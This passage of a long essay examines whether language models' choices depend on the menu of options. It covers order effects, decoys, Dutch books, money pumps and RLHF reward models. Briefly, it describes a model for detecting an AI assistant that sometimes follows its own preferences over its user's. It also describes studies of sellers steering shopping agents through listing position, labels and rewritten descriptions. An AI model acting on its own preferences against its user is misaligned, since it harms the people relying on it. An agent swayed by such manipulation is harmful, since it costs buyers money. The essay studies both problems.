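The two versions are not quite equivalent, because the second doesn't say what happens if exactly half choose B. That omission can hardly explain such a large shift, but expectations about other voters might explain some of it. B is dangerous only if few others choose it. If everyone reads the same prompt, a model has reason to expect more votes for B when the wording makes B sound attractive. The wording would then carry information, as it does when a surgeon chooses to mention deaths. Telling the models what share of the others had chosen B would remove this explanation.

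Responding to the order of a list is harder to justify. Teng and colleagues shuffled the options once and found that 20.0% of answers changed in Qwen3-8B and 11.9% in Gemma 4 12B. After they trained the models on shuffled lists, about 7% still changed. Shuffling changed 4.7% of Jev's answers, compared with 1.3% when they repeated the question unchanged. Putting every list in alphabetical order makes the answers stable but only hides the sensitivity to order. Reversing that order changed 7% to 8% of the trained models' answers.

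### Changing the situation

A change of situation adds facts about the chooser or the occasion while the options stay the same. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) used a set of about 140,000 questions to ask 12 models to choose between cheaper and better versions of everyday products. They kept the products, prices and product descriptions the same, but before the question they described the purchase with details that research on shoppers associates with either enjoyment or practical needs. For example, the buyer might be buying a treat rather than making an ordinary purchase, or paying with a gift card rather than from a checking account.

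All 12 models chose the better version more often when the description suggested enjoyment, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Calling the purchase a treat rather than ordinary raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card raised it by 36%. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to these changes, and letting the Qwen 3 models reason first sometimes made them more sensitive.

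Sun and colleagues also tested an explanation from a theory of human choice. According to the theory, people who see a purchase as a treat care more about quality and less about price. The researchers varied the price and quality of the better version and measured how strongly ten of the models responded. The models showed both predicted changes in 26% of the combinations of model and cue, the opposite of both in 12%, and one without the other in 62%. If each change were equally likely to go either way, about 25% of combinations would show both by chance, so the results provide little support for the theory. Every model was still less likely to buy the better version when its price rose and more likely when its quality rose.

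Some of these cues give the assistant a good reason to choose differently. A buyer who says they want an upgrade has stated a preference. A gift card is much weaker evidence of what the buyer wants, especially since the buyer in these questions could keep any unspent balance. A human assistant might still use the gift card to buy something nicer, but would find that choice harder to justify to a careful employer.

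Shopping assistants also respond to cues that people mostly ignore. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that attaching short persuasive messages to a product shifted the assistants' choices by anywhere from a negligible amount to more than 50 percentage points. In the same study, the messages shifted human shoppers' choices by 9.9 points overall, and product order shifted them by 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

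In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with what they choose in particular cases. They put 23 general questions to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and followed each with concrete cases that differed in one feature at a time. GPT-4.1's probability of choosing in line with a principle differed by an average of 0.37 between the general question and the concrete cases, and Gemini's differed by an average of 0.36.

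Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of the cases that follow, a car can avoid five pedestrians only by hitting two other people. Someone who accepts the first sacrifice can reject the second without contradiction, because the principle they accepted doesn't cover two deaths. Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, and in the case that follows, the model must call a nurse "she" or "he". Since the prompt allows no neutral answer, choosing "she" once is much weaker evidence of a stereotype than repeatedly choosing "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers would be.

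### Tests of the axioms

Other researchers have tested whether language models' choices meet the conditions of expected utility theory. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) asked ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between two gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. They presented each pair in both orders and in six formats, for a total of 60,000 choices.

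Because the answers varied, the researchers tested probabilistic forms of transitivity. In one version, if a language model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time. The researchers compared how well the data fit statistical models with and without such a condition. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all of them for language models that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions.

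This is some evidence against cycles, but it does not show that the models had preferences. A model that chose between the gambles at random, with equal probability, would also meet the condition. So would a model that always chose the first gamble listed. Song and colleagues combined the results from both orders, so that model would appear to choose each gamble half the time.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, on all four conditions of expected utility theory.

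| Condition | What the model does | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compares two options twice, in both orders | It calls them incomparable, or its answer depends on the order |
| Transitivity | Compares every pair from a set of three options | Its answers form a cycle |
| Continuity | Compares a certain $20 with a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% | It switches between them more than once |
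| Independence | Compares two options, then compares them again after both are mixed with the same third one | Its preference reverses |

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that violations of the conditions were widespread, but that having models reason before answering, rather than answer immediately, substantially reduced them.

In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their monetary gain. A model that passes may only have calculated the expected payoffs correctly, which does not reveal a preference of its own. A model that calls two options incomparable fails the completeness test, but an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses by remembering which options it has turned down.

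All four tests compare two options at a time, so none would detect the guest's norm. The portfolio experiment illustrates how much such tests can miss, since its models' choices were close to perfectly transitive but no model satisfied IIA.

### Telling a norm from an error

To find out whether a norm explains a system's choices, an observer could proceed as follows:

1. Write the norm down before seeing the choices, including the scale it uses and the ranking it leaves in place.
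2. Use the norm to predict choices from menus that the system has not yet faced.
3. Change things that the norm treats as irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and check that the choices stay the same.
4. Compare the norm's predictions with random choice and with other simple rules.

The first step rules out norms invented to fit the choices.

The proposed norm for the hotel assistant is never to book the most expensive room, but to book the most expensive of the rest. Suppose the observer has seen the assistant choose from the lists in the first two rows below. Three rules explain both choices, and the last two rows can be used to tell the rules apart.

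| Rooms, in the order listed | Second most expensive | Middle price, or the lower of two | Second on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $900, $300, $200 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $200, $300 | $200 | $200 | $300 |
| $900, $300, $200, $100 | $300 | $200 | $300 |

If the assistant takes the $200 room from the third list and the $300 room from the fourth, the proposed norm is the only remaining explanation. The norm also predicts that adding cheaper rooms to a list of two or more won't change the choice, but adding a more expensive one will. A general tendency to be distracted by extra options is unlikely to produce this pattern.

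Real systems make occasional mistakes, so the observer has to decide how many to allow. With ten new lists of four rooms each, an assistant choosing at random would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of matching the norm at least nine times. The observer can also repeat identical questions to measure how often the system changes its choice. If it does so 2% of the time, shuffling the lists should not change much more than 2% of its choices.

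The comparison with other rules matters because errors can be predictable too. Khan and colleagues could predict Laya's accuracy on longer lists, but that does not make its mistakes a norm. The Jev study is a good example of how to make this comparison. Before collecting the data, Rajput and colleagues wrote down what IIA predicted for a paraphrase, along with the prediction of a rival theory in which a copy takes support only from the option it copies. They found that the results fell between the two predictions and reported that neither theory was right.

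By this standard, few of the measured effects look like norms. A news topic cannot make a banking label more accurate, so Jev's response to unrelated labels is probably an error. Its response to similar labels is harder to judge, because a list can show how finely the person asking wants to divide the subject. The effect of the third portfolio also seems to be an error. That portfolio was worse than both of the others, and a guest who never takes the largest slice would not choose differently because a smaller one was added. The effect was also strongest in models that favored one letter even when both portfolios were identical.

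An instruction can give a model a norm before it chooses. When Tak and colleagues told some models to act as if they were afraid, those models almost never gambled. Someone unaware of the instruction might think they were just very averse to risk. But the instruction does not fully explain their behavior, since they did not gamble even when told to act only mildly afraid.

A developer could avoid the question by removing menu dependence. The system that Teng and colleagues built scores each option without access to the others, so reordering or adding options can't change the odds between any two. Its accuracy is within a percentage point of that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. But this design also makes the guest's norm impossible to follow, which doesn't matter for sorting bank messages but could matter for dividing a cake. The medium slice would get the same score whether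 or not there was a large one, unless its description mentioned the large one.

### An AI that misreads the menu

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI that has one fixed ranking but may misunderstand which options are on the menu. For example, an AI asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization might recommend one from a political science journal because it understands "economics" too broadly.

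For each menu S, the model specifies a set I(S) of the options the AI takes itself to be choosing from. This set may omit options on the menu and include options that are not on it. The AI recommends the option in I(S) it ranks highest. The only restriction is that if S is part of a larger menu T, then I(S) must be part of I(T).

An observer can use this restriction to infer part of the ranking. Suppose the AI recommends x from S and y from T. Then x is in I(S), so it is also in I(T). Since the AI chose y when x was also in I(T), it must rank y above x. Kops and Tsakas prove that choices fit their model if and only if rankings inferred this way never form a cycle, a condition they call No Shifted Cycles.

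The guest's choices violate this condition if the guest takes a slice that is alone on the plate. The guest takes m from {m} but s from {s, m}, so s must rank above m. But the guest also takes s from {s, m} and m from {s, m, l}, so m must rank above s.

If the observer only looks at menus with at least two slices, they can no longer draw the first of these inferences and can mistake the norm for a misreading. The model can explain the choices as those of an AI that wants the largest slice but always overlooks the largest one on the plate. This explanation works for any number of slices, because a slice that is not the largest on a small plate is not the largest on a bigger plate that includes it either. The AI therefore still notices every slice it noticed on the smaller plate, as the model requires.

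Offering only m can then show whether the AI misreads menus or follows a norm. If it takes s from {s, m} and m from {s, m, l} because it misreads menus, it must be overlooking m in {s, m}. The restriction on I(S) then implies that it also overlooks m when m is the only slice, so it would recommend something that isn't on the plate. A norm-follower would take m, provided its norm allows taking the only slice.

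The choice of explanation matters because the remedies differ. Kops and Tsakas suggest that an AI that fits their model be trained on more data so that it learns to interpret menus correctly. This is good advice if the AI overlooks options, but if it has noticed the largest slice and declines it to be polite, training it to take that slice would teach it to ignore good manners.

The model treats some positional norms differently from others. A voter who always wants the middle candidate, or the lower-numbered one when two are in the middle, chooses 2 from {2, 3}, 3 from {2, 3, 4} and 2 from {1, 2, 3, 4}. The first two choices imply that 3 ranks above 2, and the last two imply that 2 ranks above 3. The kind of misreading that Kops and Tsakas allow cannot explain these choices, even if menus with only one option are excluded, though the voter's rule is no less reasonable than the guest's.

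### An AI with preferences of its own

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, starts from a different worry, that an AI choosing on someone's behalf may be pursuing preferences of its own. In the Luce Alignment Model, the probability that the AI chooses x from a menu S is

α · u(x) / (sum of u over S) + (1 − α) · v(x) / (sum of v over S)

where u(x) is a positive number for how much the user values x, and v(x) is the same for the AI. With probability α the AI follows the user's preferences, and otherwise it follows its own. Suleymanov calls α the AI's compliance, and the similarity of u and v its alignment. An AI with very different preferences could still choose exactly as the user would, as long as its compliance was perfect. But a small drop in compliance could then do a lot of harm, which is why it is useful to measure the two separately.

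This is possible because the user's choices satisfy IIA, as would the AI's if it always followed its own preferences, but a mixture of the two generally does not. Suppose an assistant follows the user's taste in hotels half the time and its own the other half. Between hotels x and y, the user would pick x 80% of the time and the AI would pick y 80% of the time, so the assistant books each equally often. Then a hotel z opens, which the user would pick 75% of the time and the AI 50%. The assistant now books x 15% of the time and y 22.5%, so the odds between them have changed from even to 2 to 3. The odds shift toward y because z replaces more of the choices that follow the user's taste, which favors x, than of those that follow the AI's.

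Suleymanov proves that if the model is correct, an AI that violates IIA has preferences that differ from the user's, and acts sometimes on its own preferences and sometimes on the user's. An analyst who can also observe the user's choices can then calculate u, v and α. An analyst who can observe only the AI's choices can usually recover both sets of preferences if there are at least four options, but cannot tell which set is the user's.

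The guest's norm does not fit this model for any values of u, v and α. Adding an option increases the denominator of each fraction, so it can only reduce the probability of every existing option. But when the large slice is added, the guest's probability of taking the medium one rises from 0 to 1. The model also doesn't fit less reliable norm-followers. If an assistant books the $300 room 10% of the time from a list of two and 90% of the time once a $900 suite is added, no mixture of two fixed sets of preferences can explain the increase.

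An analyst should therefore check whether any option became more likely to be chosen when options were added, before reading a violation of IIA as a sign of misalignment. This check won't catch every mistake. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label became slightly less likely, as the Luce Alignment Model requires, but its odds against the original wrong label rose. An analyst who assumed that model would attribute the rise to a second set of preferences. A simpler explanation is that Jev partly recognized the two wrong labels as names for the same thing.

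Under the model, an assistant that follows its user faithfully can also look misaligned. Suppose it is the user who never takes the most expensive room, and the assistant copies the user perfectly. The assistant's choices violate IIA because the user's do. If the analyst has a record of the user's own bookings, the same pattern will appear there, showing that the model's assumption about the user is wrong. With only the assistant's bookings, the analyst could still reject the model because the $300 room became more popular when the suite appeared, but could not tell whether the rule came from the user or the assistant.

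## Measured losses of language models to bets, trades and decoys

Researchers measure exploitability by calculating the largest profit that someone could guarantee by trading or betting against a model's answers. Counting how often the model violates a condition such as transitivity does not show how much the violations could cost. Suppose two shopping assistants each have one cycle in their preferences, but the first would pay a cent per trade to go around it and the second would pay $50. A test of transitivity would give both the same score, though only the second would be worth a trader's time.

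*Revealed Rationality* mentions money pump indices, which measure how much an adversary could extract from a buyer's inconsistent choices. It uses a different measure, partly because these indices can jump when the buyer's choices change only slightly. Suppose an assistant spends $8 a week on fruit. It buys four apples when apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and four oranges when the prices are swapped. A trader who noticed this could buy four of each fruit for $4 in its cheap week and sell them to the assistant for $8 in its expensive week. Over two weeks, the trader would make $8 from the $16 the assistant spends.

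Measured losses of this kind can be tiny. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. On average, its choices became consistent once the researchers ignored cases where the purchase it rejected would have saved less than 0.3% of the budget. In the fruit example, the corresponding figure is 50%. But the experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and larger tests might find more inconsistency.

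### Bets against stated probabilities

A Dutch book is a set of bets at an agent's own odds that loses the agent money whatever happens. To make one, a bookie only has to notice that the odds are inconsistent.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day. A rise or fall counts as small if it is within one standard deviation of the stock's recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334.

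Suppose the model will buy or sell tickets at these odds, and each ticket pays $100 if its event happens. A trader buys a ticket on the small fall from the model for $40.00 and one on the small rise for $38.33, then sells the model a ticket on a small change in either direction for $81.67. The trader now has $3.34.

| What the stock does | The trader collects | The trader pays out | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
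| Small fall | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Small rise | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Larger move | $0 | $0 | $3.34 |

The three tickets have a combined stake of $300, so the guaranteed profit is 0.0111 per dollar staked. This number also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent, meaning consistent with some probability distribution. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would be enough. Forecasts can be coherent without being accurate, as they would be if a forecaster were certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

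Andrews and Sarkar calculated this profit for 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed the model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the stock, and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

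The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral Small 3.2's forecasts coherent on a typical stock-day would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

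Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. One experiment added a short note from the person asking, which should not have affected the forecast. Most of the seven notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit, and irrelevant details could increase it about tenfold. One of the most damaging notes said that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such a remark could cause incoherence by pulling every answer toward 70%. A model that would have given 50% to an event and 50% to its opposite might then give 55% to both. A trader could sell it a $100 ticket on each, for $110 in total, and pay out only $100.

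More relevant information did not always help. A count of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the profit, but a news headline about the company and instructions for making the forecast each increased it. Random variation could explain little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical every time the researchers repeated a question.

Asking all 14 questions together reduced the profit almost to zero. This is the fairer test, because an agent counts as exploitable only if it knows the whole series of offers in advance, and a model that answers each question in a separate session does not have that information. GPT-OSS-120B nearly passed it. Rabinowicz's point that competent reasoners can be exploited only when they decide issues one at a time seems to fit the model well. But a company that let the model set odds for separate customers would still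 lose money to anyone who placed bets in several sessions.

No one could have collected these profits, because the models were not offering real bets. Andrews and Sarkar therefore treat them as a measure of incoherence. They also caution that forecasts of stock returns may not be representative of forecasts on other subjects.

### Different odds for the same claim

Training itself may cause a model to give different odds for the same claim in different contexts. Developers first train a language model to predict text by rewarding it for giving high probability to the words that come next. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that a model that did this perfectly could still be open to a Dutch book.

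Suppose two authors each wrote half of a model's training texts about two mountains, A and B. The first author says that A is higher and writes formally 80% of the time. The second says that B is higher and writes formally 20% of the time. A formal text is then four times as likely to come from the first author. So a model that had learned these texts perfectly would give an 80% probability that A is higher when asked formally, and 20% when asked informally.

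A trader can ask informally and buy a $100 ticket on A for $20, then ask formally and sell one for $80. The two tickets cancel out whichever mountain is higher, and the trader keeps $60. The profit is $0.30 per dollar staked, or half the difference between the two probabilities. More data or a larger model would not prevent this loss, since the model has already learned the texts perfectly. Its answers within each context are coherent, so a test that used only formal questions would not detect the problem.

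The model treats the style of a user's question as evidence, even though the user can choose any style and the choice has nothing to do with the height of the mountains. One could object that this is rational because the style of a text is evidence about who wrote it, but Dragonevskiy accepts that only for the training texts.

Dragonevskiy also looked for such differences in four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 in every model, which was the original criterion for ending the project. But that measure pooled several kinds of bets within a single question format. Afterwards, Dragonevskiy compared answers to the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

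| Model | Average profit per dollar staked | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means that the two answers differed by more than 50 percentage points. This result is weaker evidence than a planned test would have given, because Dragonevskiy chose the comparison after seeing the first results, and the differences may have causes other than the one in the proof. A low profit does not show that a model's answers are correct. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost certain of nearly everything, and a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer in every format loses nothing to these bets.

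### Why a norm does not excuse inconsistent odds

The guest can say that taking the medium slice is a different outcome on each plate, because it is polite from one and greedy from the other. But no difference in outcome explains why the model valued a ticket on mountain A differently in Russian and in English, because the ticket pays $100 in the same circumstances either way.

Sen defended the guest on the grounds that choices assert nothing. That defense doesn't apply to a model's stated probabilities, because they are assertions. If a model gives both 80% and 20% for the same claim, its answers contradict each other.

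A model can still have good reason to change its answer if the context contains relevant evidence, as the offer of cocaine did for the person invited to tea. For example, someone who asks whether A is *really* higher may have read something that casts doubt on it. But a trader who rewords the question for profit gives the model no such evidence, so the rewording doesn't justify a different answer.

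Norms can also affect what a forecaster says without changing what they believe. A weather service might deliberately overstate the chance of a storm so that people take shelter, but it would have no reason to sell bets at those odds. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that a model's stated probabilities may not match its "true" beliefs, if it has any. A model might also give different probabilities when playing different roles, such as a forecaster and a gloomy character in a novel, so *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model a fixed role and testing whether its answers are coherent within it.

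### Money pumps and repairs

According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* that Dutch books can directly exploit language models' incoherent probabilities, and money pumps can exploit their intransitive preferences. They also proposed ways to repair these vulnerabilities.

How often a money pump would work depends on how often models have cyclic preferences. Song and colleagues found little evidence of cycles in Llama models' choices between gambles, so a trader offering those gambles would have had few opportunities to exploit the models. Models may be less consistent when they compare things that are harder to price.

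One possible repair is to change a model's training data. *Aligning with Logic* tested whether models' judgements were transitive, stayed the same when the order of the options changed, and reversed when the question was negated. It then introduced REPAIR, which refines and adds to the training data to make a model's judgements more consistent.

Another option is to correct the probabilities after the model gives them. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation, the nearest coherent probabilities are 60% and 40%. Dragonevskiy tried this on a small model without retraining it. The correction removes the sure loss, but it does not reliably make the answers more accurate. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their negations. For claims paired with paraphrases, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%, because forcing two poor guesses to agree sometimes moved them further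 from the truth.

A repair that only removed cycles from a model's choices would not change a norm like the guest's, because the guest's choices from pairs already form a consistent ranking. But a repair that made the model rank two options the same way on every menu would remove the norm, even if the model had never lost anything by following it.

### Adding a decoy

Whoever writes the menu can profit from menu dependence without a series of trades, as the hotel did by adding a $900 suite. Suppose the guest is at a café and values the small slice s at $1 and the medium slice m at $3. They take s if the café offers only s and m, but m if it also offers the large slice l. The large slice is a decoy, an option added to change which of the others someone chooses.

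Since m is worth $2 more to the guest than s, the café could charge $1.90 more for it and still sell it. The guest would gain 10 cents by their own standards, so the café would not have exploited them. But the café would gain far more, and it could keep l in the display case to use again.

Decoys also work on people who follow no such norm. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) mention the retailer Williams-Sonoma, which began selling a larger and more expensive bread maker. Sales of its existing model then rose, although its price and quality had not changed. The decoy, like the large slice, was the larger option.

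A shop that sells two laptops might add a third as a decoy. The best-known kind of decoy is clearly worse than one of the original options but not the other.

| Laptop | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 hours | $600 |
| Long-lasting | 20 hours | $900 |
| Decoy | 18 hours | $1,000 |

The decoy is worse than the long-lasting laptop on both price and battery life, but has a better battery than the cheap one. The attraction effect is a switch from the cheap laptop to the long-lasting one when the decoy appears. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) explains it with a theory in which the decoy changes how the other two options rank on each attribute. In a simple version, suppose a buyer looks only at ranks and gives price a weight of 0.6 and battery life 0.4. Without the decoy, the cheap laptop is one place ahead of the long-lasting one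 on price and one place behind on battery life, so it wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With the decoy, it is still one place ahead on price but is now two places behind on battery life, so the long-lasting laptop wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

An assistant that never buys the most expensive laptop, but buys the most expensive of the rest, would make the same switch. To tell the two buyers apart, the shop could give the $1,000 laptop a 25-hour battery. The norm-follower would still choose the $900 laptop, since it is no longer the most expensive. The buyer who looks at ranks would go back to the cheap one, because no laptop would now fall between the other two on battery life.

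Language models seem susceptible to such decoys. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites work by Itzhak and colleagues, who found the attraction effect in models tuned to follow instructions. The paper also reports that decoys shift people's choices by 20% to 30%.

An honest assistant can also create a decoy by accident when it writes a shortlist for someone. Guo and colleagues study buyers who give extra weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. Suppose a buyer can choose between three products, and the assistant knows what each is really worth to them.

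| Product | Worth to the buyer | Price | Gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| B | $70 | $35 | $35 |
| C | $30 | $25 | $5 |

The shop used to sell only A and C, with A at $62. Quality stood out because A was worth more than three times as much as C but cost only about two and a half times as much. The buyer chose A and gained $38. The assistant now correctly recommends A and B as the two best products. Price stands out in this pair. A is worth $30 more than B and costs $25 more, but if the buyer gives price 30% extra weight, the extra $25 feels like $32.50. They switch to B and gain $35, which leaves them $3 worse off than before, even though A is still available at a lower price.

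In this theory, an AI agent choosing for the buyer would pick A and avoid the mistake. This assumes that the seller's presentation of the products doesn't influence the agent.

### Shopping and negotiating agents

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested that assumption in a mock online shop, with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyers. The experimenters randomly varied the products' position, price, rating and labels to measure the effect of each separately. They also calculated how much a seller could raise a product's price after improving its position or label and still leave the model as likely to choose it as before.

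| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the second row to the first | price could roughly double | price could roughly double | +17% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |

By this estimate, a seller who moved a $20 mouse pad up one row could charge about $40 and still sell as many to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. The buyer would lose the difference. The label's effect is easier to defend, since a shop's recommendation is usually some evidence of quality and people also respond to it. All three models were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored.

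Telling the models to ignore position did not reduce its effect much, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain text list. Telling them to prioritize price as well made their choices depend more on price and less on the label, but some of the effect of position remained.

Sellers can also use AI to find out what makes the buyer's model more likely to choose a product. In the same study, a second model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised the share of an iPhone cover by 23.6 points.

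In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 13 of 17 models were sensitive to the order of products that the experimenters had matched, and usually favored the one they viewed second. The buyer loses nothing from this if the two products are equally good and cost the same, though the seller of the first loses a sale. However, the study also found that doubling the price of one product only modestly affected how often the assistants chose the cheaper one.

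Researchers can measure the buyer's loss more directly in simulated markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes one in which AI assistants order meals or hire contractors for customers, and other AI agents represent the businesses. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. If the average price is $20, a suitable meal for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off, while an unsuitable one at the same price leaves them $18 worse off.

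GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they received the three most suitable businesses for each request. Bansal and colleagues also had an ordinary search return between 3 and 100 results, in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants. As the list grew, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

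A longer list of options would never lead to a worse choice by an assistant that compared them all by the customer's standards, since it could still choose from the first three. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. They also strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible for a busy person, but taking the first offer is harder to defend for software that can read a second one in moments, especially if the first is not acceptable.

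In a negotiation, the other side can also influence an assistant through its opening offer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites simulated bargaining in which AI sellers got higher prices when instructed to anchor, which means opening with a figure that pulls the negotiation in their favor. An opening price of $900 can affect what seems reasonable in much the same way as a $900 option on a menu, even if nobody expects to pay it.

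Most of these losses fall on the customer, and the assistant may not have violated its own standards. Buchanan and Foster point out that people who delegate decisions to a model also give authority to its preferences, which they may never have seen. A money-pump test cannot detect this problem, because it measures losses by the preferences of the agent making the trades. The marketplace experiment could detect it because the researchers knew what each customer wanted.

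As a simple defence, an assistant's developer can shuffle the products before the model sees them, so that sellers gain nothing on average from a better position, and remove any product that is worse than another in every respect. Removing such products would eliminate the laptop decoy. Neither step would protect the guest at the café, because the large slice works as a decoy anywhere on the menu and is not worse than the other slices. The guest would have to ask whether the large slice is really for sale. If the café would refuse to sell it, the medium slice is the largest available, and the guest's norm forbids taking it.

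## Training a model whose right answer depends on the menu

Shuffling products protects an assistant from sellers, but a developer who wants a model to politely take the smaller of two slices and the middle one of three still has to train it to do so. The usual way of training on people's preferences makes that surprisingly difficult.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then tune the language model to produce answers with high scores.

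### One score for each slice

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer x to y is

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

where r(x) is the score, or reward, of x. For a larger menu, the denominator includes every option on it. The odds of x over y are then e^(r(x) − r(y)) whatever else is on the menu, so the formula satisfies IIA.

Suppose labelers who know the rule against taking the largest slice compare the slices two at a time and make occasional mistakes. They favor s over m by 9 to 1, m over l by 9 to 1, and s over l by 81 to 1. Rewards of 2.2 for s, 0 for m and −2.2 for l fit these labels almost exactly, because e^2.2 is about 9. When all three slices are on offer, the same rewards give s an 89% chance of being chosen, m 10% and l 1%. A language model tuned to maximize reward would take s, but the norm requires m.

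More labels of this kind would only make the scores more precise, and the developer would have no warning that anything was wrong. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry scores can fit a connected set of comparisons perfectly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. The slices pass this test, since ln 9 + ln 9 − ln 81 = 0. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that allows cycles and scores pairs of answers instead of single answers. Such a model would not help either, because the guest's choices from pairs contain no cycle.

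The failure depends on what the reward model takes as input. A chatbot's reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so if the prompt lists the slices, "take m" can score high when l is on the plate and low when it isn't. Pairwise labels would then be enough, because labelers could compare "take m" with "take s" for the full plate. The problem remains if the score belongs to the slice itself, as when a robot learns how good each outcome is. It also remains if every plate in the training data holds two slices, because a preference for smaller slices fits those choices as well as the norm does.

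### Why larger menus can make things worse

A developer might instead have people choose from larger menus. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can backfire if each answer still has only one score. Suppose 60% of people want a detailed answer and 40% want a short one. If they choose between one of each, the detailed answer gets the higher score. If they choose from two equally good detailed answers and a short one, each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the short one gets 40%, so the short answer gets the highest score even though most people want detail.

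Xu and colleagues found the same effect in a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 as the labeler. GPT-4 chose GPT-4's informative answers over GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time. When each training menu held one answer from each model, the reward model scored GPT-4's answer higher in about 70% of test pairs. When each menu held three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the reward model learned to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

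The risk is greater if the language model is already good. Suppose it writes all the answers on the menu, and 80% of them are of the kind that most people prefer. Under Xu and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, when menus have two answers, training favors that kind only if more than 50% of people prefer it. The threshold is 60% with three answers and 66% with four.

Training on larger menus doesn't get such a reward model to learn the guest's norm either. Suppose the training data contain all four plates of two or three slices equally often, and labelers always choose as the guest would. They never take l, so its score keeps falling during training. They take s from {s, m} but m from the full plate, so the best compromise gives s and m equal scores. No other mixture of plates makes the model right on both {s, m} and the full plate. If full plates were three times as common as {s, m}, for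 example, the model would favor m over s by 3 to 1 on both.

### Mistaking the menu

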